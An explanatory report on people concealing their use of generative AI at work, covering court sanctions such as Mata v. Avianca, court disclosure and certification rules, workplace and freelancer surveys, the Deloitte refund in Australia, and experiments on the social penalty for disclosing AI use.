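# Hidden use of AI in professional work and the rules that require its disclosure

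## What counts as hiding AI use, and what can a rule demand?

Hidden use of AI is use that a person knowingly keeps from someone who relies on the work, such as a judge reading a brief, a client paying for advice, a journal editor or a manager. AI here means generative AI, which is software that produces text, code or images in response to instructions, usually a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Lawyers, researchers, consultants and office workers took up these tools quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many do not tell the people who rely on their work. Courts, bar associations, journals and employers have responded with rules. Some rules forbid the tools, while others require people to disclose that they used them or to sign a statement that a person checked the result.

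One worry about hidden AI use is that errors can go unnoticed. Chatbots sometimes produce fabricated citations (references to a case, statute, quotation or paper that does not exist), and a reader who does not know that a chatbot wrote a passage has no special reason to look for them. Even when the work is accurate, hiding the use of AI denies the reader the chance to decide how far to trust the work or what to pay for it.

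### Silence, concealment, denial and forbidden tools

People often use "hiding AI" for four different kinds of conduct. The examples below are invented, but ordinary.

| | Law | Research | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioning AI use | A lawyer shortens a routine letter with a chatbot and never thinks to bring it up | A biologist polishes the English of an abstract; the journal has no rule about it | An analyst drafts meeting notes with the company's own AI tool |
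| Knowingly hiding it | A lawyer has a chatbot write a memo and keeps this off the bill, expecting the client to object | An author leaves a journal's AI disclosure box blank after a chatbot wrote the discussion section | A consultant rewords a chatbot's report so that the manager will not recognise it |
| Denying it when asked | A lawyer tells a judge that a brief is all human work when it is not | An author tells an editor that a co-author wrote the suspicious passage | An employee answers "I wrote it myself" |
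| Using a forbidden tool | A litigant drafts a motion with AI before a judge who bans it | A peer reviewer pastes a confidential manuscript into a chatbot against the journal's policy | An employee puts customer data into a personal chatbot account that the employer prohibits |

Only the second and third rows are hidden use by definition. Someone who says nothing because the matter never came up has not concealed anything, and some people cannot disclose their use of AI because they don't know about it. Legal databases have used AI to order their search results for decades, as UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out, so a lawyer under a rule about "any use of AI" may be breaking it without knowing.

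Unauthorised use, the last row, can be hidden or open. *From Judge Michael J. Newman (S.D. Ohio) on Use of AI*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes *Whaley v. Experian*, an Ohio case in which a plaintiff admitted using AI to prepare filings for a judge who prohibits its use for any purpose. The use was unauthorised but, after the admission, no longer hidden. People also commonly hide AI use that no rule forbids.

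### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that brought the issue to the courts' attention, involved several of these kinds of conduct within twelve weeks. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out the sequence in detail. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response that cited and quoted court decisions that did not exist.

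Steven Schwartz had researched and written the response. His firm's research database gave only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be something like "a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, then to provide supporting cases, then for more cases. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the response because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases.

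Avianca's lawyers wrote on March 15 that they could not find most of the decisions. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25, LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had again written. It attached excerpts that ChatGPT had generated and described them as what was "made available by online database", without naming a database. It also omitted that Schwartz had already searched for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, and failed to find it.

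Schwartz first acknowledged using ChatGPT in a statement on May 25, after Judge Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. The admission was incomplete, because Schwartz wrote that he had used the chatbot "to supplement the legal research performed". At a hearing on June 8, Castel asked what research it had supplemented. Schwartz had done none apart from a failed attempt to use the firm's database, and he said ChatGPT "became my last resort".

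Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance", though people often misremember the penalty as a fine for using ChatGPT. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after the March brief or the April orders.

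The cover-up mattered so much because, in the federal circuit that includes New York, a judge who raises sanctions without a request from the other side must find subjective bad faith. Sloppy research would not have been enough. The lawyers had to have known, or to have deliberately avoided finding out. Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry, swearing to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and lying about the vacation. For Schwartz, the evidence was his silence about *Varghese*, the "supplement" claim, his shifting story about when and why he had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and his failure to disclose ChatGPT in the April affidavit.

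When Schwartz concealed his use of AI, no standing order (an instruction that one judge or court applies to every case before it) yet required disclosure. A Texas judge issued the first one on generative AI on May 30, 2023, three days after the *New York Times* reported the Mata affair, according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023). The concealment counted against Schwartz as evidence of his state of mind, not as an offence in itself.

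### The older duty: Rule 11

Castel's main authority was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers papers filed in civil cases in US federal trial courts and contains nothing about AI. Under it, anyone who signs or files a paper vouches for it. This applies to lawyers and equally to self-represented litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer. They promise that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry:

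- they are not filing the paper for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's facts have a basis too.

A fake opinion is not existing law, so anyone who files a brief relying on one breaks the second promise, unless they made a reasonable inquiry and were still fooled. A lawyer also breaches the rule by continuing to rely on a filed paper after learning that it is wrong, as happened in *Mata* between March and May. The penalty can be a fine, a reprimand, compulsory training or payment of the opponent's costs, but it must go no further than deterrence requires.

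Rule 11 covers the content of a filing and the care taken in preparing it, but not the choice of tools. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot without telling anyone, but reads every case and files something sound, has kept every promise on the list. People disagree about whether that is a gap. Grossman and colleagues regard AI-specific orders as largely redundant, since blind reliance on a chatbot already violates the rule. *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* (Barksdale, 2026), a federal magistrate judge's email to the committee that drafts the rules, proposed a fifth promise, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited".

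### Five kinds of rule

The AI-specific rules differ in what they make a person assert, and so in what counts as a lie.

| Rule | What the signer asserts | What makes the assertion false |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Usually nothing about AI in words; filing the document implies obedience | Any use of a banned tool, however good the result |
| Disclosure rule | That AI helped produce the work and, if the rule asks, which tool and for what | A wrong or incomplete account; under some rules, silence after use |
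| AI certification | That a person checked whatever AI generated | Nobody checked it, even if it happens to be right |
| Declaration of non-use | That AI did not produce the document | Any use that the declaration covers, sometimes including mere rewording |
| Accuracy certification | That the cited authorities exist and the citations are correct, whatever the tool | An invented or wrong citation, even one that a human made up |

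Everything in the first four rows depends on how the rule defines AI. Greenberg's *Order on the Use of Generative AI and Shadow Counsel*, a federal magistrate judge's template for a ban, exempts information from the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis but covers the AI summaries that Google and Bing put above their search results. A lawyer who uses one of those summaries to prepare a filing therefore breaks the ban, even without opening a chatbot.

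A disclosure rule can also turn silence into a false statement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. A party who files a brief without the disclosure, even by oversight, "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared using generative artificial intelligence". In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), the court applied this rule to a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions and ended up with 11 quotations that appeared in neither. It found that he had falsely certified non-use by saying nothing, but it sanctioned him under Rule 11 for the invented quotations.

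Real rules often mix the types. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025), issued by a federal judge in Colorado, requires a signed statement with every filing. Depending on the facts, the statement is either a declaration of non-use or a disclosure joined to an AI certification, and it covers AI-drafted language even if a human edited it later. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Denver posted a rule in November 2026 under which filers certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. This certifies the act of checking, though it resembles an accuracy certification. On that wording, if no one checked the citations, the filer has signed a false statement even if every citation is accurate.

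Declarations of non-use make the most sense for testimony, where the words are supposed to be the witness's own. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note SC Gen 23* requires affidavits and witness statements to declare that generative AI did not produce their content, which includes "strengthening or diluting" or rephrasing the evidence. The note still allows preparatory work with AI, so the declaration can be true even if AI helped prepare the document. In England, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has proposed a similar declaration for trial witness statements but none for documents that name the lawyer responsible for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*.

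Accuracy certifications, by contrast, do not address AI use at all. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* notes that Florida's top court adopted one that took effect in June 2026. Hidden AI use does not breach such a rule as long as the citations are accurate.

One litigant in Colorado challenged a court's power to ask how a document was written, arguing that a standing order on AI compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and intruded on work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which US law protects. The judge rejected these arguments as "without merit", in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprints, but a one-line dismissal by a trial court settles little. The work-product objection seems stronger against a rule that requires people to identify which passages came from a chatbot than against one that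 requires them to say only whether they used one.

Disclosure rules are limited in practice by what can be proved. Anyone with a law library can check a certification of accuracy, but to show that a declaration of non-use is false, a court generally needs an admission, a log of the prompts, or the kind of mistake that chatbots make. Careful users leave no such mistakes.

### How anyone knows about hidden use

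The same difficulty affects research on the subject. What is known comes from three instruments, each with its own blind spot.

In self-report surveys, people report whether they use AI and whether they tell anyone. These surveys are the only direct way to measure intent, because only the user knows whether an omission was deliberate. But they miss people who also hide their use from the surveyor, and people who do not realise that a tool contains AI. The results also depend heavily on the wording. People who deliberately hid their use and people who saw no reason to mention it would both answer yes to a question such as "Have you ever used AI without telling your manager?"

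A detection estimate uses statistics to infer how much of the text in a collection of documents was written with AI. Chatbots favour some words and phrasings more than human writers do, so an analyst can compare documents from before and after chatbots became available and calculate what share of AI text would explain the change. The method doesn't rely on authors to report their AI use honestly. However, it gives a share for the whole collection and is much weaker evidence about any one author. Grossman and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a detector wrongly flagged the work of students who were not native English speakers. Detection also misses AI that supplied ideas, research or analysis but left no trace in the prose. Because the estimate covers both disclosed and hidden use, measuring concealment requires comparing it with the number of authors who disclosed.

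Records of people caught are the most concrete of the three, with names, dates and penalties. The best known in law is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. By its own description, it does not track all AI use in court filings. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and hidden use that introduced no errors, but it includes litigants who used AI openly and got a citation wrong. Such records therefore reflect the tools' error rate at least as much as their users' honesty. Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer cases worldwide in 2026 and credits greater awareness of the problem and better models. If models invent fewer citations, the count can fall even if hidden use increases.

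## How common is hidden AI use at work, and do employers' rules change it?

Surveys of people who use AI at work have found that from about a third to well over half of them hide it. The results vary mostly because pollsters asked different questions and counted different groups of people.

The largest survey is an academic one, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It polled 48,340 people in 47 countries, with funding from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Only those with jobs, "more than 32,000 workers" according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, answered the questions about work.

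The other main surveys come from companies that sell workplace software. *Reshaping Flexible Work* (2025) comes from Ivanti, which sells IT and security tools. *The Fall 2024 Workforce Index Shows Executives and Employees Investing in AI* (2024) comes from Slack, a messaging service whose owner, Salesforce, sells AI agents to businesses. Two polls of American workers, WalkMe (2025) and *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), come from WalkMe, whose product guides employees through unfamiliar software.

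| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | "At your work, how often have you…" followed by "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own" | 57% for the pair |
| Slack | 17,372 desk workers in 15 countries, AI users or not, August 2024 | Would be uncomfortable admitting to a manager that they had used AI for at least one of 11 common tasks | 48% |
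| Ivanti | Generative AI users among more than 6,000 office workers, February 2025 | Are keeping their use secret from their employer | 32% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI, July 2025 | Have claimed not to use AI, to avoid judgement | 49% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI, June 2026 | Have passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |

The quoted wording in the first row is the questionnaire's own. The other rows follow the companies' summaries of what they asked.

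### Why the figures differ

Slack's 48% is the share of desk workers who said they would be uncomfortable telling a manager they had used AI, so it does not measure hidden use. Slack put this hypothetical question to all the desk workers it surveyed, though only about a third of them had tried AI. People who were comfortable telling a manager were 67% more likely to have used AI for work than people who were not, so much of the discomfort came from people with no AI use to hide. Workers also counted as uncomfortable if they were uncomfortable admitting to just one of the eleven tasks, such as writing a message to a colleague.

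The 57% from Gillespie and colleagues concerns actual behaviour, but over an unlimited period. Their scale ran from "never" to "very often", and they counted everyone who answered "rarely" or above, so a person who once kept quiet about a chatbot-drafted email in 2023 counts the same as one who conceals AI use every day. The figure also combines two behaviours, which the body of the report joins with "or" and the executive summary with "and", so it is hard to tell how many people had done both. Ivanti's 32% is worded in the present tense, and "keeping it a secret" suggests a settled practice, so it is not surprising that fewer people admit to it.

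Question wording does not explain all of the variation, however. Claiming not to use AI is narrower than avoiding the subject, yet 49% of WalkMe's 2025 respondents said they had done it, far more than the share of Ivanti's respondents who were keeping their use secret. Some of the difference may be because the WalkMe question covered any past occasion and the sample was American. Results may also vary a great deal between online panels of self-declared AI users.

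The choice of denominator matters even more. Ivanti found that 42% of office workers used generative AI at work, so its secret users were about 13% of all the office workers it surveyed. In the Melbourne study, 27% of employees never used AI at work. If the 57% applies to all the others, about 42% of all employees had at some point been less than open about their AI use. These shares of all workers differ by a factor of three, although the headline percentages differ by less than a factor of two. The surveys also covered different countries. EMARKETER's *AI at work* lists Ivanti's as the US, the UK, Australia, Germany, Japan and France, all rich economies, whereas the Melbourne sample includes India, China and Nigeria, where at least 80% of employees use AI at work regularly.

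Press coverage tends to leave out which workers a survey's percentages refer to. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described WalkMe's 2026 respondents as "working U.S. adults", but WalkMe had interviewed only those who use AI on the job. Many Americans still rarely use AI at work. *AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary of a Gallup poll of 23,700 US employees in February 2026, reports that 13% use it daily and 28% use it a few times a week.

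Several other recent figures are higher but describe narrower groups or different conduct. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, an article on the payroll and HR company Deel's website, cites an April 2026 ResumeBuilder survey in which 62.8% of workers who were already anxious about layoffs had never told their manager that AI was doing the work. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* reports research by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office professionals had used AI tools at work that they thought were not permitted. This is unauthorised use, though some of those people also hid it, for example by working on personal devices.

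Polls on hidden AI use can include many workers who simply saw no need to mention it. BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* reports on a small survey for the software brand Slingshot, with 500 respondents across the US. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* breaks down the 45% by age. Workers under 29 mostly said they feared being judged or seeming to cut corners, while older workers usually said they saw no need to mention AI. The 45% includes both groups, although the second is not hiding anything in the sense used here.

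### Is concealment falling?

WalkMe reports that the share of workers who had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. It attributes the decline to workers "becoming more comfortable". Lichtenberg goes further, suggesting that lying became unnecessary once people believed in their own skill.

The 48.7% baseline may not measure the same behaviour as the 2026 figure. WalkMe's 2025 announcement contains no figure for passing off work, but it does report that 49% had claimed not to use AI, and 48.7% rounds to 49%. This could be a coincidence. If it is the same number, the 2026 comparison is between two different behaviours and the decline means very little. Even if the questions match, the share of people who have *ever* done something should not fall 16 points in a year among the same people. Some of the change must come from differences in the sample,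 new AI users who have had less time to conceal anything, or less candid answers.

Sponsors' interests are a reason to treat all the company surveys with caution, but not to dismiss them. WalkMe's respondents wanted guidance built into their everyday tools, which is what WalkMe sells. Ivanti presents secret AI use as a security risk, and it sells security software. Companies are more likely to distort the picture by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to headline than by inventing data. KPMG also has an interest, since it advises companies on AI, but the university team ran the Melbourne study independently, published its questions and screened out inattentive respondents. The Melbourne study is therefore the best documented of these surveys, even though its headline figure is one of the loosest measures of concealment.

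Gillespie and colleagues warn that their anonymous survey may still understate misconduct, because respondents like to look good. But counting innocent silence about AI use as concealment inflates the reported figure.

The surveys suggest that roughly a third to somewhat over half of employees who use AI have at some point kept their use from an employer or presented the output as their own. About a third is a more plausible figure for those who do so regularly, though it rests largely on Ivanti. The two estimates for the whole workforce, 13% and 42%, are too far apart to average. None of the surveys measured whether people kept quiet *because* someone would have wanted to know, which is the information needed to settle the matter.

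### Freelancers and their clients

Surveys of employees alone cannot show whether a boss already knows about AI use that an employee hasn't mentioned. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked both freelancers and clients from platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where there is no HR department and each client sets the rules.

The researchers, from two American universities and IBM, interviewed 41 freelancers and sorted their habits into types, then surveyed 100 more. They asked 145 clients matching questions and collected the clients' written AI policies. Finally, they showed those policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what they thought each one meant.

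About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. Many said that clients cared about speed and that they would lose jobs to cheaper competitors without it. The 41 interviewees handled disclosure in these ways:

| Practice | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Disclose only if the client asks | 16 |
| Disclose, but stress that AI only assisted and a human made the decisions | 9 |
| Decide case by case, for example by how sensitive the project is | 8 |
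| Disclose up front, in the proposal, the contract or a note with the work | 5 |
| Do not disclose | 3 |

Most of those who kept quiet did so because they saw AI as similar to email software or a spell-checker and thought mentioning it would be awkward, not because they were afraid. They also inferred permission from the terms of a job. One saw an order for 500 spreadsheet tasks, due by the following Wednesday, as "a clear green light for AI".

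Most clients (81%) encouraged AI use in some capacity. 39% wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible, 23% wanted it used for minor tasks, 14% for major ones, and 5% were happy for AI to automate the work entirely. Another 14% discouraged it altogether. Freelancers seem to have underestimated how many clients would allow AI. 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to use it, while 78% of clients said they would permit it, but with samples of this size the gap could be chance (p = 0.083).

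Clients and freelancers disagreed about who should raise the subject of AI use. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose it without being asked, but under 9% of freelancers said they would. About 54% of freelancers thought disclosure unnecessary, compared with 41% of clients. The overall difference was statistically significant but moderate in size (p = 0.021, d = 0.41, where d is the gap in standard deviations).

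Nearly two thirds of freelancers believed that clients could usually recognise AI work by sight. Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability to tell at 3.1 on a five-point scale, and the platforms gave them no detection tools. One freelancer, who also worked as an instructor and could spot AI in students' work, took a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". A freelancer can therefore honestly believe that a client has knowingly accepted AI use when the client hasn't noticed it.

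Silence based on that belief leaves the client just as uninformed, but it is not hidden use. But the interviewee whose remark gave the paper its title understood that some clients would want to know. That person said it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission, because the benefits of AI outweighed the risk of meeting a client who objected.

Clients and freelancers also disagreed about what counts as a minor use of AI. Both considered proofreading and summarising minor. Clients uniformly considered generating ideas a major use, but many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor. Freelancers consistently considered drafting emails minor, while clients said it depended on the recipient and considered an email to a customer major. Both parties can therefore accept a rule such as "AI for minor tasks only" without realising that they disagree about what it allows.

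### Do written policies make people more open?

Employers' policies on AI are often missing or unclear. About two in five employees in the Melbourne study said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know. Among AI users, 56% had used a tool at work without knowing whether it was allowed. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 51% reported conflicting guidance on when and how to use AI.

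Gillespie and colleagues found that AI users were more likely to have put sensitive company information, such as sales or customer data, or copyrighted material into public AI tools if their organisation had a policy on generative AI. The raw figures were 67% where the organisation banned it, 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among people unsure whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective.

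They may be, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The comparison covers only people who use AI, and in a workplace with a ban those are disproportionately the people willing to ignore it. The 67% leaves out colleagues who obeyed the ban. Employers are also more likely to write a policy if their staff handle sensitive data or have already leaked some, and people who have read a policy are better able to recognise a customer list as "sensitive" when a pollster asks. Gillespie and colleagues caution against inferring causes from their data, which come from a single round of self-reports. The figures also measure uploading data, which people can do without hiding their AI use.

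Employees with AI training were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use, a category that includes concealment (63%, compared with 46% of those without training). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. They suggest this is because confident users had formed their habits before any guidelines existed, or felt entitled to decide for themselves, rather than because training makes people careless.

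Slack's results suggest that formal permission is only a small part of the problem. Among workers who would be uncomfortable telling a manager they had used AI, 21% cited company policy, the least common reason. More than twice as many worried that using AI was cheating or would make them look less competent. Experiments would be needed to show whether colleagues and managers think less of people who disclose. Fortune (2024), covering an earlier Slack report, noted that about 43% of secretive AI users said their companies did not encourage AI. That figure alone shows little, because Slack found a few months later that 45% of workers in general lacked explicit permission to use it.

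The last stage of the freelance study comes closest to testing the effect of policy wording. Each of the 100 freelancers read five client policies, one from each level of permissiveness, from "no AI" to full automation. Because the same people judged all five levels, differences between the levels cannot be explained by careful freelancers working for careful clients. The freelancers were much more willing to disclose AI use under policies that allowed it than under bans. Some reasoned that under a ban, disclosure would only confirm misconduct. But the clients who had written the bans expected freelancers to tell them about violations.

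Hwang and colleagues conclude that encouraging AI use makes workers more willing to be open about it. Their result fits that conclusion, but the freelancers were stating intentions about imaginary jobs, with no money or reputation at stake. They could also answer that disclosure did not apply because they would not use AI, so some who seemed less open under a ban may have intended to obey it. Some of the policies had never governed real work, because the researchers asked clients without a policy to write one for the survey.

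Most clients who allowed AI for minor or major tasks thought disclosure was unnecessary, but around half of freelancers reading those policies thought they would have to disclose their use without being asked. Freelancers were therefore most ready to disclose AI use to the clients who least wanted to be told. They also thought restrictive policies allowed more than clients intended, and permissive policies less.

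Much of the confusion comes from unclear wording in the policies. Some clients wrote "no AI" and then listed uses they would accept. Others told workers to use "common sense", or barred AI from "sensitive topics" without naming the topics. Several asked for reports of AI use without saying whether a grammar check counted. Freelancers who had already worked under explicit policies interpreted new ones more accurately, which is some support for writing rules down, provided they name actual tasks.

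This evidence does not show whether a written policy makes people more or less open about using AI, because the surveys asked people only once and the freelance study measured intentions. To find out, an employer would have to introduce a disclosure policy in some teams and not others, then compare what people disclosed with their actual use, for instance from company chatbot logs. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that bans do not reliably stop AI use and may discourage people from admitting it, and that people often misread vague permission.

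### The Deloitte report

Freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that a client who objected to AI could end the contract or demand a refund, although none described an actual conflict. The consulting firm Deloitte, a much larger supplier, did repay a client in 2025. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the firm about A$440,000 to review its system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025, and the text did not mention AI.

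Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In early October the department posted a corrected version, which removed the false references and disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

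It is less clear that Deloitte hid its AI use from the client. According to the corrected report, the department held the licence for the tool, which ran on the department's cloud account. Some officials may therefore have known about it from the start, though the public and the people affected by the welfare system did not. The corrected report did not attribute the false references to AI, although chatbots make this kind of mistake. As in *Mata v. Avianca*, the disclosure came only after an outsider tried to look up the sources. A notice in the July version would have given readers a reason to check the footnotes sooner, but someone would still have had to check them.

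## Does admitting AI use cost people anything?

Most experiments support the workers who told Slack that admitting AI use would make them look less competent. When evaluators learn that AI helped with someone's work, they usually trust the person less and think them lazier or less able. This disclosure penalty tends to be small to moderate, and a large study of Microsoft engineers found no sign of it.

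In these experiments, evaluators see the same piece of work, or the same description of a worker, and the researchers vary only the information about AI. A difference in ratings therefore cannot come from AI users doing worse work. Some experiments compare the version with AI to one that doesn't mention AI, while others compare it to one stating that the person did not use it. The first comparison is the relevant one for a worker deciding whether to keep quiet.

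### Trust, and the cost of being found out

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, and preregistered them by filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Ober (2025) reports three of the results in the university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the researchers softened the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output.

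Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when the user admitted it. But a person who stays silent loses no trust unless somebody finds out. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as an admission, anyone who thought the chance of exposure was below one half could still expect to lose less trust by staying silent. Careful users leave few traces, so many people could reasonably think the chance is much lower than that.

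In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann argue that a mandatory disclosure rule needs robust enforcement because the people who obey it lose others' trust. Without enforcement, they argue, honest people will bear an undue share of the burden.

The same paper reports a smaller experiment in which 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw a spinning loading icon and no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other, an effect size of d = 0.46.

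Cohen's d expresses the size of an effect as the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Here the gap was 0.43 points and the standard deviation about 0.945, so d is 0.46. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If you drew one person at random from each group, the person who saw no disclosure would report more trust about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect. A negative d means that the rating went down.

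Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different rating scales. A percentage fall depends on where the scale starts, so Ober's falls of 16%, 18% and 20% cannot be ranked against a d from another experiment.

The warehouse result is imprecise because the study had so few participants, with a rough 95% range for d of 0.05 to 0.87. The scenario may also exaggerate the penalty, since many people would find it callous to fire someone with a letter written by a chatbot. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised AI use far less for technical tasks, such as writing code, than for tasks that bind people together.

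### Laziness, competence and the person judging

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) reported four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, which Dolan (2025) describes in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a human coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups, so needing help does not fully explain the low ratings. The researchers varied the employee's age, occupation and gender across 384 descriptions, and none of these changed the result.

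In another of the experiments, 497 people imagined completing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to disclose the tool.

The judgements can also affect hiring. The researchers had 1,718 people act as managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily and those who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed, so they had a reason to set prejudice aside. Managers who did not use AI still tended to pick candidates who never used it, while managers who frequently used AI leaned towards the daily users.

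The last experiment, with 1,006 people, varied the job. Evaluators who did not use AI thought AI users were lazier and less suited to manual work, such as writing notes by hand. When the job was sending personalised emails, which clearly suits AI, the penalty disappeared and evaluators thought AI users were a slightly better fit.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told evaluators about the AI use, so evaluators had no chance to reward workers for disclosing it themselves. Evaluators also knew nothing else about the workers, and Reif expects that a reputation for hard work might weaken the effect.

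Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu found a similar split between users and non-users of AI among software engineers at a large Chinese technology company. In their experiment, 1,026 engineers reviewed identical Python code, attributed to a male or female engineer who had or had not used AI. When reviewers believed that AI had helped, their average rating of the engineer's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, a drop of 9% (d = -0.31; Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). If one reviewer were picked at random from each group, the one who had not heard of any AI use would give the higher rating about 59% of the time.

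Reviewers rated the code itself about the same (7.02 and 6.90, a gap that chance could easily produce) but thought an engineer who used AI was less able. Lowering that rating somewhat may be reasonable rather than prejudiced, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if a tool wrote part of it. Reif and colleagues' participants concluded from a few lines of description that the person was lazy, which is harder to defend.

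Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not used the company's AI coding tool. They lowered the competence rating by 0.90 points, while reviewers who had used it made no significant distinction. A year after launch, only 41% of the company's engineers had tried the tool.

The results by gender are less secure than much of the coverage suggests. Women's ratings fell by 0.83 points (d = -0.42) and men's by 0.41 (d = -0.21). In an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai said that male engineers were not penalised, which does not fit a fall of 0.41. The figures also do not firmly establish that women fared worse. A rough calculation, assuming equal group sizes, suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if reviewers treated men and women alike. The largest effect in the study, a fall of 1.79 points (d = -0.89), occurred when men who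 had not used the tool rated women who had. It rests on a small part of the sample, so it is the figure most likely to shrink if the study were repeated.

Reif and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference by gender. Fortune (2026) describes a test with identical résumés in which reviewers were 22% more likely to question the trustworthiness of "Emily" than of "James". But both groups of reviewers believed that AI had helped. Without a comparison group that had heard nothing about AI, the test cannot separate a penalty for using it from an ordinary bias against women.

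Gai's team also asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding if they used AI. Average agreement was below 2 on a seven-point scale for both men and women, so most engineers did not expect a penalty. Of those who expected little or no penalty, 61% had used the tool, compared with 33% of those who strongly expected one. The survey cannot establish whether the expectation or the use came first, but some engineers may avoid the penalty by not using AI rather than by hiding their use. Gai told HR Reporter that compulsory disclosure would probably push some people to give up AI and others to lie about how much they use it.

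### Reviewers who nearly all use AI

If the penalty for admitting AI use comes from people who do not use AI, it should be hard to find in a workplace where almost everyone does. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. They report that Gai's team found a penalty of d = -0.46 among non-users and -0.02 among users.

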